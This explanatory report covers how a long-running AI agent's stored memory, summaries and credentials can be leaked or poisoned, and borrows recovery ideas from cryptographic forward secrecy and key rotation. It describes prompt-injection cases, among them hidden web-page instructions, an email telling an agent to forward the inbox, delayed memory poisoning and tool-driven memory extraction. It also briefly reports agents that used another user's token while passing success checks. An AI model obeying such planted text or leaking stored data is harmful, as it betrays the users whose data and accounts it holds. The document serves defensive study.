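# Limiting the damage when a long-running AI agent's context leaks or its memory is corrupted

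## What does a long-running agent store, and how can one bad interaction do lasting harm?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses software tools to work towards a goal. It reads a request, calls a tool such as an email client or a database, reads the result and chooses the next step. Some agents now work on the same job for weeks, and to do so they store notes, summaries, schedules and access tokens. An attacker who gets into a single conversation with such an agent may learn what happened before it and influence what the agent does afterwards. Some possible ways to limit this damage come from cryptography, where designers of encrypted messaging have long had to plan for stolen keys.

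*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts an agent as always-on if state from earlier interactions can shape or authorise what it does now, even if the program does not run continuously. This includes a support agent that sits idle from Monday to Thursday and then resumes a customer's case from its notes. An episodic agent resets after every task, so the argument for its safety is short: if the current prompt is clean and the user has authorised the current tool calls, the agent behaves well. That argument fails for an agent that acts on old records, because it may still be using a bad note from last month even when today's prompt is clean.

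### Which parts outlive a session

The model itself retains nothing from one session to the next. Apart from its training, all it has to go on is its context, the text it receives at one step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, write the context at step t as

I_t = [p_sys, C_t, M_t, H_t, O_t]

where p_sys is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), C_t the conversation so far in this session, M_t long-term memory, H_t the scheduled tasks and O_t the latest tool result. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles this text and carries out the tool calls that the model requests.

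When the session closes, C_t and O_t drop out of the context, but M_t and H_t carry over to the next session. In the open-source agent that Xu and colleagues tested, M_t is a text file that the harness adds to the system prompt at the start of every session. The agent can edit this file with its own file tool, so anything it writes there becomes a standing instruction to itself. H_t is a second file that lists tasks. By default, a timer starts the agent every 30 minutes with an instruction to carry out those tasks, with no person present.

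Commercial products work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, documentation for developers building on its Claude models, describes an agent that keeps a directory of files and is automatically instructed to view it before doing anything else. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, begins each session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it relies on instruction files that people write and notes that Claude writes from their corrections and preferences. Several agents can also share one store, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lists Netflix among the companies whose agents carry context across sessions. All of this is persistent memory, meaning anything the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one.

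Long conversations outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing older turns with a summary that Claude writes. OpenAI offers a similar function that reduces the size of the context while preserving the state that later turns need. This preserved state matters for security because an agent in its third month may still have the gist of its first week in its context, so anyone who reads the context also reads some of the history. If the older turns contain a false statement, the summary may repeat it without naming the document it came from.

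An agent system may also store state that nobody can read as text. As a model reads, it computes intermediate values for each piece of text, and a server may store these values (in what engineers call the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender system that keeps such values for a user's profile and reuses them across requests. It also reports an experiment on a reasoning cache in which reusing the stored values could lead to different decisions than recomputing them from the same visible text, because the stored values carried information from the context in which they were first computed. An operator who inspects or deletes only text could therefore miss information held in the stored values. The evidence comes from one kind of cache, and how often this matters in deployed agents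 is an open question.

Agents also hold credentials, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists among the things an agent needs in production besides a good prompt. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. The issuing service sets when a token expires, and ending the session doesn't change that. Ding and colleagues mention cached credentials that still grant access long after the user meant them to lapse. They also include the agent's past actions, such as payments made, messages sent and files deleted, which are easy to overlook because they aren't stored in the agent. The operator has to be able to trace these actions back to the records that led to them, and often can't literally undo them.

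### Prompt injection, leaks and poisoned memory

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a stationery wholesaler's web page might list paper sizes and contain small print telling any software that summarises the page to finish with a remark about penguins. If a user asks an agent for a summary and it returns the correct paper sizes and the remark, it has followed an instruction the user never gave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, traces prompt injection to systems that lack a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The injection in this example is indirect because it arrives in something the agent reads. It would be direct if the user typed it.

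The same brief describes a malicious case, in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. This particular attack works only if the agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An agent that deals with other companies on its owner's behalf tends to need all three.

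The penguin remark is a trivial hijack, because someone other than the user steered the agent. In a leak, the attacker reads some of the agent's state, which can happen without a hijack, for instance through a stolen backup. The email attack combines the two, because the attacker hijacks the agent to make it leak. Memory poisoning means getting false facts or instructions stored in persistent memory, where they affect later sessions. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) observes that memory holds valuable information about users and also shapes behaviour and drives tool calls. Poisoning exploits that influence on behaviour, while a leak exposes the information.

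Prompt injection and memory poisoning aren't rival labels, and one attack can be both. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, point out that "direct" and "indirect" describe how the text arrives, while "memory poisoning" describes what it corrupts. They divide an attack that crosses sessions into injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. The useful step is the separation of persistence from incorporation. If P is everything the system has stored, then at any one step the harness loads only a portion of it,

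p = Access(P)

and the model sees p. Text elsewhere in P survives without affecting that step. So a poisoned note can lie unused for weeks until some request causes the harness to load it, and a run of normal behaviour is weak evidence that the memory is clean.

Microsoft illustrates the delay with a simplified, hypothetical case that draws on vulnerabilities outside researchers had reported to the company. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions. The assistant processes the document but takes no immediate action. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's content into its memory. From then on, the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, built a working demonstration of memory manipulation using a simple travel assistant that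 could book and cancel trips and read outside websites.

Xu and colleagues planted instructions and then ran five further rounds, each with a fresh agent. How often the planted text took effect depended heavily on the model, but it didn't steadily decline over the rounds. Their explanation is that the chat history resets while the file stays the same, so the model gets practically the same input each round. For that reason, the test can't settle what happens when an agent rewrites and condenses its own notes over weeks, which might either dilute a planted sentence or entrench it.

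### Four attackers

It helps to separate attackers by what they hold, since a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

An attacker might read a single context, perhaps in a debugging log that reached the wrong person. What the attacker learns depends on what the harness had loaded at that step. If the agent had just viewed its memory directory and was working from a compaction summary, the context could reveal much of the agent's history, along with any access tokens in the text.

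A thief who later takes the storage gets the memory files and the transcripts, possibly including things the owner believes are gone. In the service that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents, for example, every change to a memory creates an immutable version, so that developers can audit changes and recover earlier content. This history would help an operator undo a poisoning, but it also gives the thief old text. The service retains versions for 30 days, even if the memory itself is deleted, and developers who want the content gone have to redact it from the history with a separate command. Session transcripts remain until someone deletes them.

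The holder of a copied credential has no further need of the agent. They connect to the mailbox or the payment service from their own machine, where the agent's logs don't reach, and wiping the agent's memory leaves their access intact until someone revokes the token. (A credential broker, a trusted component that attaches credentials to requests so that the agent never sees them, aims to prevent the copying.)

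The last type of attacker has the least access and relies on the agent to store their text. In Xu and colleagues' model, a third party places content in an email, a web page, a document or a tool result and then leaves. They cannot read or write the memory file or modify the harness, so the text enters memory only if the agent saves it. Xie and colleagues make similar assumptions and add that the attacker can't force the harness to load the stored text later and need not know what the user will ask. The agent may also summarise the text, so the stored version may differ from the original. Stronger attackers can change memory files directly. *Bad Memory* (2026) cites a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory files, with effects that persisted across projects, sessions and reboots.

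One person can have several of these roles. For example, someone who writes text that the agent stores can also read the agent's context if that text makes the agent send the context to them.

### Three parts of the damage

The damage can be divided into three parts by time. *Past data exposed* is what the attacker learns about the period before the compromise. *Actions possible during the compromise* are those the attacker could bring about between the first foothold and its discovery. *Influence that remains afterwards* is whatever still steers the agent or grants access after the operator has noticed and dealt with the original entry point. This report treats the parts separately because their remedies barely overlap. For example, erasing old notes reduces what an attacker can learn about the past, but limiting unauthorized payments requires a different control, such as a spending limit.

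| Attacker | Past data exposed | Actions possible during the compromise | Influence that remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one context | Whatever the harness had loaded at that step | None, unless the text contained a credential | None, with the same exception |
| Steals storage later | Memory, transcripts, retained old versions | None, unless the storage held credentials | None, with the same exception |
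| Holds a copied credential | Everything the account can read | Everything the account permits | Access until revocation, plus any changes made in the account |
| Has text in the agent's memory | Whatever the agent can read and send out | Whatever the agent's tools permit | The stored text, and later notes that draw on it |

### The purchasing assistant

To put numbers on these quantities, suppose a company runs a purchasing assistant that divides its work equally among twelve suppliers. It handles 40 conversation turns a day, where a turn is one message and the agent's response. It can use email, payments and cloud storage. At the end of day 60, it reads a poisoned document from a supplier and stores text from it in persistent memory. The operator discovers this at the end of day 74.

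By the time the assistant reads the document, it has handled 60 × 40 = 2,400 turns, or 200 per supplier. How much of this history an attacker can obtain depends on what the assistant kept and what one session can load. The compromise then lasts 14 days, from day 61 to day 74, and covers 14 × 40 = 560 turns, about 47 per supplier. This is 19% of the 2,960 turns the assistant has handled by the day of discovery. In each of the 560 turns, the assistant could send email, make payments and change files.

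The remaining damage is harder to count. The assistant has been writing notes for two weeks, and some of them may be based on the poisoned text, either directly or through a summary that omits it. A token that someone copied on day 61 still works on day 75 unless it has expired or the operator has replaced it. Deleting the supplier's document doesn't correct the notes or disable the token.

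## What do forward secrecy, post-compromise security and key rotation guarantee in cryptography?

Cryptographers also divide the damage from a theft by time. Forward secrecy limits what a thief can learn about the period before the theft, and post-compromise security restores protection afterwards. Key rotation limits how much depends on any one key. Each guarantee holds only under certain conditions, so anyone who applies it to another kind of system, such as an AI agent, has to check that the conditions hold there too.

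### Forward secrecy

Suppose Alice and Bob exchange encrypted messages, and an eavesdropper records them but can't read them. In a simple design, Alice picks a random session key for each conversation and sends it to Bob encrypted under Bob's long-term key. If the eavesdropper steals that long-term key a year later, they can recover every session key in the recording and read every conversation.

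*Authentication and authenticated key exchanges* (Diffie, Van Oorschot and Wiener, 1992) sets out a key exchange without this weakness. It defines a protocol as having perfect forward secrecy if disclosure of the long-term secrets does not compromise the session keys from earlier runs. In a mailing-list post, Just traced the phrase to a 1989 paper by Günther and gave the plainer definition that he and Vaudenay used in 1996. That definition drops the word "perfect" and requires that the loss of a long-term secret not expose the keys of sessions that someone wiretapped earlier. Everyday usage has shifted slightly since 1992, as NCC Group's *Perfect forward security* notes, and engineers now apply the term to most systems in which the current key can't decrypt earlier data.

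Protocols with forward secrecy typically use the long-term key only to prove identity. Alice and Bob each generate a temporary secret, compute the session key from the two secrets, and erase the secrets and the session key when the conversation ends. Someone who later steals Bob's long-term key can impersonate him in new conversations but can't use it to decrypt the old ones.

The guarantee covers recorded ciphertext, the encrypted messages. If Bob's phone keeps a readable history of the conversation, a thief who gets into the phone can read it. Deleting the history may not be enough. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025), the specification behind the messaging app Signal, warns that an attacker with low-level access to a device might recover deleted keys or plaintext, which would defeat the protection.

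### A one-way chain of keys

Alice and Bob can also change keys with every message. Let H be a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but that nobody can reverse in practice. They start from a shared random key k(1) and compute

k(i+1) = H(k(i))

To encrypt message i they use a separate message key,

m(i) = G(k(i))

where G is a second one-way function. After each message, both of them compute the next chain key and erase k(i) and m(i).

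Suppose a thief copies the contents of Alice's device at step 5, when it holds k(5), and also has a recording of all the encrypted traffic. The thief computes m(5) from k(5) and reads message 5. Applying H to k(5) gives k(6), which gives m(6), and so on for as long as the chain runs. The thief needs m(4) or k(4) to read message 4. Alice has erased both, and the only way to get k(4) from k(5) is to reverse H, so messages 1 to 4 stay safe.

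This depends on Alice having erased every copy. If an old backup contains k(2), the thief can compute forwards from there, and only message 1 stays safe. A leftover message key does less harm because nobody can compute any other key from it. When messages arrive out of order, Signal can therefore store a missing message's key on the recipient's device until the message arrives. An attacker who intercepted that message could read it by later stealing the key, so Perrin and colleagues advise deleting such keys after a suitable interval.

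| What the thief finds at step 5 | Messages the thief can read |
|---|---|
| k(5) | 5 and all later ones |
| k(5) and a stored message key m(3) | 3, 5 and all later ones |
| k(5) and a backup that contains k(2) | 2 and all later ones |

In every row the thief can read all later messages, because H is public and its only input is the current key. For example, a computer can get k(1000) from k(5) in a fraction of a second by applying H 995 times. Changing keys more often wouldn't help, since the thief can compute each new key just as Alice does.

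A chain like this suits messages that each party decrypts once and in roughly the right order, but it works less well for stored notes, because their owner may need to reread any of them at any time. Puncturable keys are meant to handle that case by letting the owner give up the ability to decrypt one chosen item.

### How fresh secrets restore protection

To shut the thief out, Alice and Bob have to add something to the chain that the thief can't predict. The more general form of the chain has an input x(i) at each step:

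(k(i+1), output key) = KDF(k(i), x(i))

Perrin and colleagues list three properties of a KDF (key derivation function) chain. Forward security means that past output keys look random to someone who learns the current chain key. Break-in recovery means that future output keys also look random to that person, provided later inputs have added enough entropy (unpredictability). Resilience means that the output keys look random to anyone without the chain key, even someone who chooses the inputs. To work out future output keys, an attacker therefore has to know the chain key and know or predict the inputs that follow.

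Alice can't just send Bob a random x(i) under the current key, since the thief would decrypt it. Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets the two of them agree on a secret in public. They choose a prime p and a number g, which anyone may know. Alice picks a secret a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p, and Bob does the same with a secret b. Each then raises the other's number to the power of their own secret, and both arrive at the remainder of g^(ab). With p = 23 and g = 5, the secrets 7 and 3 give the public numbers 17 and 10, and both parties compute 14. An eavesdropper could find these secrets by trial and error, but with numbers of realistic size that is out of reach for ordinary computers. (Signal uses a variant based on elliptic curves.)

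Earlier messaging protocols tended to have one of the two properties. Signal's *Advanced cryptographic ratcheting* compares SCIMP, which used a hash chain, with OTR, which used repeated Diffie-Hellman exchanges. SCIMP had excellent forward secrecy but recovered poorly after a theft, and OTR was roughly the opposite. The Double Ratchet combines the two mechanisms. Every message carries the sender's current Diffie-Hellman public value. When a new value arrives, the recipient feeds the resulting shared secret into a root chain, which supplies new starting keys for the chains that produce message keys.

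In the same theft at step 5, but with the Double Ratchet, the thief copies everything on Alice's device, including the root key, the chain keys and Alice's current Diffie-Hellman secret a, and then loses access. Alice sends messages 5 and 6 on the existing chain, and the thief reads them. Bob replies with messages 7 and 8, which carry a public value made from a new secret b′. The thief combines that value with a and reads these messages too. When Bob's reply arrives, Alice's device generates a new secret a′ and encrypts message 9 with a key that depends on g^(a′b′). The thief has neither a′ nor b′, so they cannot read message 9 or anything after it.

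In this example, four messages leaked after the theft. If Alice had sent a hundred messages before Bob replied, the thief would have read all of them. In *How fast do you heal?*, Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues measure recovery by how many messages an attacker can exploit before the channel is secure again.

The recovery also depends on Diffie-Hellman staying hard to break. Perrin and colleagues say that the ordinary Double Ratchet's recovery offers no protection against an attacker who copies a device today, records the traffic and waits for a large enough quantum computer. They specify a second, quantum-resistant ratchet that runs alongside the first, with each encryption key depending on both. The quantum-resistant public keys are much larger, so the devices spread them over several messages, and this second ratchet takes longer to recover from a compromise.

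### What post-compromise security means

Informally, a protocol between Alice and Bob provides post-compromise security if Alice still has a guarantee about her communication with Bob after an attacker has compromised Bob's secrets. Researchers commonly believed that no protocol could provide such a guarantee. *On Post-Compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) gave the first formal definitions of the property. Signal's designers had already built a form of recovery from compromise by then.

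The common belief was mostly right. Garratt's doctoral thesis, *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (2018), which includes the joint work, proves that no stateless protocol can provide this guarantee once the attacker has learned Bob's long-term key. A stateless protocol starts each session from the long-term keys and new random numbers, and carries over no secrets from earlier sessions. An attacker with Bob's key can also generate random numbers, so Alice cannot tell the attacker from Bob.

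One way around this result is to assume less damage. In a weak compromise, the attacker can use Bob's key for a while but never gets a copy. This can happen if Bob keeps the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request without releasing the key. (A hijacked agent that reaches its accounts through a credential broker is in a similar position, since it can use the credentials but can't copy them.)

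Even then, protection doesn't automatically return when the attacker loses access. Suppose Bob proves his identity by signing his Diffie-Hellman public value. While the attacker has access to the module, they choose a secret z, get the module to sign g^z in Bob's name and save the signature. Weeks later they present it to Alice and pass as Bob. To prevent this, Alice can send a fresh random number at the start of each session and require Bob's signature to cover it. The attacker can't have obtained a signature on a number Alice hadn't yet chosen, and Garratt proves that a protocol with this change recovers from weak compromise. Google's QUIC protocol and OPTLS, a proposal for the web encryption standard TLS 1.3, both had this flaw. They let a server sign a temporary key once and use the signature until an expiry date, so an attacker with brief access to the signing key could get a credential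 that outlasted that access.

Total compromise means that the attacker actually learns the long-term key. Recovery is still possible if Alice and Bob carry a changing secret from one session to the next. Call it IS(i), for intermediate secret, and let σ be the secret that they establish in the current session. Garratt's construction computes

session key = KDF(σ, IS(i−1), 0)

IS(i) = KDF(σ, IS(i−1), 1)

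and then erases IS(i−1). Suppose the attacker steals everything Bob has after session 10, but Alice and Bob complete session 11 without interference. The attacker may have watched session 11, but they don't know σ, so they can't compute IS(11). If they try to impersonate Bob in session 12, the long-term key is no longer enough. A single clean session is sufficient, however many compromised ones came before it.

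### What an active attacker can still prevent

If the attacker reaches Alice before Bob does, however, they can use the stolen long-term key and the current intermediate secret to complete session 11 in Bob's name. Alice's stored secret then matches the attacker's instead of Bob's, so the mechanism meant to exclude the attacker locks Bob out. Bob will notice when he next tries to reach Alice. To avoid detection, the attacker has to stay between Alice and Bob in every later session, relaying and re-encrypting their messages.

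The Double Ratchet has similar limits. According to Perrin and colleagues, it is designed to recover when the attacker only watches the traffic after the theft. An active attacker could keep substituting their own Diffie-Hellman values or use the stolen identity key to open new sessions as the victim. They could also alter the device's random number generator to predict its future secrets. Perrin and colleagues therefore tell users who suspect a compromise to replace their keys or devices immediately.

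An attacker who has stolen nothing can also exploit a changing secret. If they block a message at the wrong moment, Alice may have moved on to the new secret while Bob still has the old one. Garratt proves that in any one-round protocol that recovers from total compromise, an attacker with temporary control of the network can permanently stop two parties from communicating. In his three-message solution, Bob keeps possible new values until a later message from Alice confirms which one she is using.

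Features outside the protocol can undo the recovery as well. TextSecure, the app that preceded Signal, used a ratchet much like the one described above. It also let people use several devices, each with its own chain but all with the same long-term identity key. Garratt explains that a thief with Bob's identity key could register a new device in Bob's name, and Alice's app would accept it. The attacker could then start a new chain with Alice, even if the chain between Alice and Bob's real phone had recovered.

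Group chats are harder to protect because one member's stolen keys can expose everyone's messages. The Messaging Layer Security protocol (MLS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9420 in 2023, arranges members' keys in a tree so that one member can refresh their keys without a separate exchange with each of the others. The group recovers once the compromised member refreshes their keys or the others remove them, so a member who rarely comes online can delay recovery for everyone. *Efficient Post-Compromise Security Beyond One Group* (Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok, 2019) found that group designs, including an early draft of MLS, recovered less fully from a compromise than separate channels between pairs of members.

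### Rotation and the cryptoperiod

Many keys encrypt files or sign software rather than protect conversations, and their owners replace them on a schedule. The US standards agency NIST bases its advice on the cryptoperiod. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of the agency's guidelines, defines this as the time span during which legitimate users may use a specific key. Limiting the cryptoperiod reduces how much data one stolen key exposes and how long an attacker has to obtain the key.

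For example, suppose the operator of the purchasing assistant encrypts its transcripts and generates a new random key every seven days. A thief who copies the current key on day 61, and who can also get the encrypted files, can read the transcripts for days 57 to 63, which contain 7 × 40 = 280 turns. With a single key for all 74 days, the same theft would eventually expose all 2,960 turns. The limit of 280 holds only if the thief has lost access by day 64, when the operator generates the next key, and the old keys weren't stored with the current one.

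Barker and Barker suggest a maximum of about one to three years for a private signing key. For a key that encrypts very many other keys in a short time, they recommend about a day or a week. They describe all these periods as rough guidelines, based more on how well people protect keys than on how strong the algorithms are. The main reason to choose one year over two is that an intruder is more likely to reach a key within two years. If someone compromises a key, its cryptoperiod ends immediately, even if it was scheduled to end later.

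Where people distribute keys by hand, each key change is another chance to expose one, and Barker and Barker say that fewer, well-controlled changes may be safer. They also warn that frequent changes can be counterproductive if errors are likely and an outage would be costly.

Stored data needs special care because its owner may need a key for decryption long after they stop using it for encryption. After an operator changes a password, the server can reject the old one, which makes a stolen copy useless. But anyone with an old key and an old copy of the file it encrypted can still read that copy, even if the owner has since encrypted a new copy under a new key. Re-encrypting a large database also takes a lot of work, which is one reason keys for stored data tend to have longer cryptoperiods.

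Key rotation alone does not restore security after a key is stolen. If the operator computes the new key from the old one, or sends it encrypted under the old one, the thief can get the new key too. A related problem with digital signatures led researchers to a more demanding model of recovery.

### Recovering when the intruder has changed your memory

In 1991, Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung proposed a model in which an attacker moves from machine to machine, somewhat like a virus. This mobile adversary might eventually visit every machine in a network, but it controls only a limited number at any one time. A system that can tolerate only a fixed number of break-ins over its whole life would eventually fail. Proactive security instead tolerates a limited number of break-ins per period and has the machines refresh their secrets between periods. Canetti and Herzberg observe in *Maintaining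 security in the presence of transient faults* that a departing attacker knows everything in the machine's memory, so the machine seems to need fresh randomness to regain security.

A small example shows how machines can refresh a secret without changing it. Suppose the secret is 7, and three servers hold points on the line y = 7 + 3x. The first server has 10, the second 13 and the third 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find the secret at x = 0, but one share on its own is compatible with any secret. For the next period, the servers jointly pick a random line through zero, say y = 5x, and add its values to their shares. They now hold 15, 23 and 31, which lie on y = 7 + 8x, so the secret is still 7. An attacker who took 10 from the first server last period and takes 23 from the second this period gets the line y = −3 + 13x and the wrong secret, −3. The servers do have to erase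 their old shares. If the second server had kept its 13, the attacker could combine it with the 10 and recover the 7. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

For this to work, the servers must be able to tell each other's messages from the attacker's, and a break-in can destroy that ability. *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins* (Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg, 2000) considers an attacker who can interfere with network traffic and occasionally breaks into servers, where they can read and change the stored keys. Suppose the attacker has just left server N. N generates a new signing key and announces the matching public key in a message signed with its old key. The attacker has a copy of the old key, so they can announce a different public key in N's name. N might ask the other servers which key they received, but the attacker may have replaced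 those servers' public keys in N's memory with fakes, which would make forged replies look genuine to N.

Canetti and colleagues solve this with a small piece of data that the intruder cannot overwrite, a public verification key stored in each server's read-only memory next to its program. The servers hold shares of the matching signing key, as in the example above, and only a large enough group of them can produce a signature. At the start of each period, N uses fresh randomness to generate a new pair of keys. The servers jointly sign a certificate stating that the new public key belongs to N for this period, and N checks the certificate against the key in read-only memory. All the servers then refresh their shares of the signing key and erase the old ones. The scheme allows at most one certificate per server per period, so once N has a valid one, the attacker can't have another in N's name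 for that period.

If N doesn't obtain a certificate, it raises an alert. The attacker may still be able to cut N off and impersonate it for a time, but N's operators will find out. Canetti and colleagues consider this alert essential for real systems, since security staff are usually well equipped to regain control once they know of an attack. Injecting false messages into a network is often much easier than breaking into servers, and this scheme lets operators detect the injection.

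The key in read-only memory is public, so the attacker can safely be allowed to read it, but both the key and the program must stay unaltered. Canetti and colleagues say that recovery is impossible if the attacker can modify the recovery code. They also assume that the attacker breaks into only a minority of the servers in each period and tampers with a limited number of the links between servers.

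### The assumptions

Each guarantee depends on a different combination of five assumptions. Once Alice and Bob share a random starting key, the one-way chain needs only reliable erasure and an honest update procedure to protect past messages. Canetti and colleagues' scheme needs all five assumptions. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory may be able to break several of these assumptions at once.

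| Assumption | Where it matters | What an attacker can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable erasure: no copy of an old key or share survives | Forward secrecy, refreshing of shares | Read recorded messages with an old key, or combine old shares to recover a secret |
| Fresh randomness: the attacker can't predict new secrets | Post-compromise security, rotation after a theft, proactive security | Compute each new key along with its owner |
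| Honest update procedure: the program that replaces and erases keys works as intended | All of the guarantees | Copy each new key, or keep the old ones |
| Root of trust: the attacker can't alter some component used to check the rest | Proving identity again after an intruder has changed stored keys | Pass off their own key as the victim's new one |
| Period without interference: some exchanges take place without the attacker altering them | Post-compromise security, which needs a clean exchange, and proactive security, which needs a majority of clean servers and enough working links | Stay between the parties indefinitely, or lock one of them out |

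## How much can a single compromised session be allowed to read?

Encryption does little to contain a hijacked session. The harness decrypts stored notes for the agent, so an attacker who steers the agent can read them without stealing any keys. How much the attacker can read depends on retrieval, in which the harness selects stored text and puts it into the context. The context holds only part of the memory at any one step, but a hijacked agent can search for something different at each step. Over a whole session, the attacker can reach whatever retrieval would return for any request the agent can make.

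*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a malicious tool's replies lead an agent to look up one topic after another in its user's memory and pass what it finds back to the tool. The attack works even though the agent can read only that user's memory. Isolating users from each other therefore protects the other users, but a single compromised session can still reach one user's whole history.

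### Why an instruction to keep secrets is not an access control

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that an operator who loads everything into a model's context can't guarantee confidentiality by telling the model not to reveal supplier A's prices to supplier B. Whether someone may see a price depends on who they are and what the company has agreed with them, and a model can't establish either from the wording of a message. The operator's rule and the attacker's text also reach the model in the same stream, and an attacker can imitate any mark of origin. They conclude that an attacker has a non-zero chance of forging any boundary a model has learned from content alone.

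This result doesn't show how large that probability is, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce it. But even a small probability matters when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a short test will probably miss the weakness, yet an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

Tests can also make a model look more discreet than it is. *MemArena* (2026) asked memory assistants questions on behalf of people who should not have received the answers, without telling the model which facts were off limits. The assistant didn't leak the fact in 4,202 of 5,475 cases, but it refused on policy grounds in only 0.7% of those 4,202 and said it didn't know in 71.5%. For one search method that could be checked in detail, the conversation containing the answer was missing from the top ten results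 for 76.7% of the questions. Much of the apparent privacy came from poor search, so better search could make the assistant leak more. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) found a similar effect with secrets that emerge only when someone joins records from several sessions. All six memory systems disclosed more of these secrets when the model received the entire store instead of the search results.

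Refusing isn't always enough either, so the dependable way to keep a secret out of the output is to keep it out of the context. Some systems in *GateMem* (2026) chose to restrict or redact an answer and then confirmed the protected fact in the accompanying text. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that secrets in the context can leave traces in harmless-looking output, even if the model refuses direct requests for them. In one experiment, a small model learned to guess from routine writing whether a particular fact about the user had been in the writer's context. In at least one case, it did better than chance on a fact that the writing never mentioned.

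### What extraction studies measure

MEXTRA, a 2025 attack, was an early test of whether someone could extract private records from an agent's memory by sending it queries, without being able to inspect the agent or its storage. *ADAM*, which Lyu and colleagues published in 2026, uses the agent's responses to estimate what kinds of records the memory holds and adapts its queries accordingly. Wizwand's leaderboard *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)* ranks ADAM above MEXTRA with all four models it lists, but its scores don't show what share of the memory either attack recovered.

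The share of the memory that an attacker recovers is easy to confuse with the attack's success rate. As Lin and colleagues explain, ADAM's success rate is the fraction of attempts that recover at least one record the attacker hasn't seen before. Suppose the purchasing assistant's memory holds one record for each of its 2,400 turns, and each query retrieves four records. An attacker who makes 30 queries and succeeds every time has a success rate of 100% but has recovered only 30 to 120 records, or 1.25% to 5% of the memory. With a success rate of 50% and 2,000 queries, they would have at least 1,000 records. To estimate the share, an operator therefore needs to know the number of queries and the size of the memory as well as the success rate.

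An attacker can get around a limit on records per query by querying more often. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) varied both the number of records the agent retrieved and the form in which it stored them. Storing summaries instead of the original text substantially reduced extraction and made personalisation slightly worse. Changing only the number of records retrieved did not substantially reduce extraction. Summaries protect the details they omit, so they help more with exact wording and account numbers than with the main facts of a negotiation.

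### When several users share a store

Many assistants serve a whole team from one memory. If the search ranks notes only by how well they match a question, Ana's question about a late delivery may bring up Ben's note about his own late delivery. The model then has Ben's note in its context while it writes to Ana.

Mudgal and colleagues traced this path in *MemLeak* (2026), using synthetic users. According to Lin and colleagues, a check on ownership blocked the path at any one of three places:

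- In storage, the operator can give each user a separate partition, so that Ana's search never runs over Ben's notes.
- During the search, the system can use an owner label on each note to exclude those that aren't Ana's.
- After the search, the system can check the owner of each result before adding it to the context.

*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that removed forbidden notes from its final results, but only after using them to expand the search query. If Alice searched for "notes" and Bob's private files often mentioned a project called Apollo, the system expanded her search to "notes apollo", which changed the order of her own results. Alice never saw Bob's text, but she could detect what it contained from that change. The developers fixed this by filtering out forbidden notes before expanding the query.

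Agents that share a store can likewise read data they shouldn't, even within one company. In an example from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a customer-support agent retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. Simple search by meaning is especially vulnerable to this because what an agent can retrieve depends largely on similarity to the query rather than on an explicit policy.

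Shared memory can do harm even without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carried one user's material into another user's results, and found that cleaning text before storing it helped in some cases more than in others. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that agents with a shared store sometimes picked up another user's access token, and 29 runs passed the official success test while using the wrong person's account. Such errors are hard to notice from the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Al Mallah and Badu-Marfo, 2026) makes a similar point about teams of agents, where private data passes through messages and shared memory that an audit of outputs doesn't cover.

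### Authorization before context

Labels for each user don't help the purchasing assistant much, because it works for one company and deals with twelve outside parties. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, labels each memory with its audience instead, meaning the people who were in the conversation when the agent recorded it. For each new turn, the system works out who is present from the channel's own records, such as the sender and the list of participants. It then admits a memory F to the context of conversation C only if

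V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

where V(C) is the set of current viewers and Aud(F) is the memory's audience. Put simply, everyone present now must have been in the audience then. The system assembles the prompt only after this check, so the model never receives a memory that failed it.

If the participant records are missing or contradict each other, the system assumes that anyone might be watching and admits only public information. Suppose the company's buyer agrees a discount with supplier A, and separately discusses delivery dates with suppliers A and B together. The rule gives these results:

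| Present now | Discount (audience: buyer and A) | Delivery dates (audience: buyer, A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and A | Admitted | Admitted |
| Buyer and B | Withheld | Admitted |
| Buyer, A and B | Withheld | Admitted |
| Buyer alone | Admitted | Admitted |
| Unclear | Withheld | Withheld |

The rule also limits where planted text can spread. A false note from a conversation with supplier A keeps that conversation's audience regardless of its contents, so it can't enter a conversation that includes supplier B.

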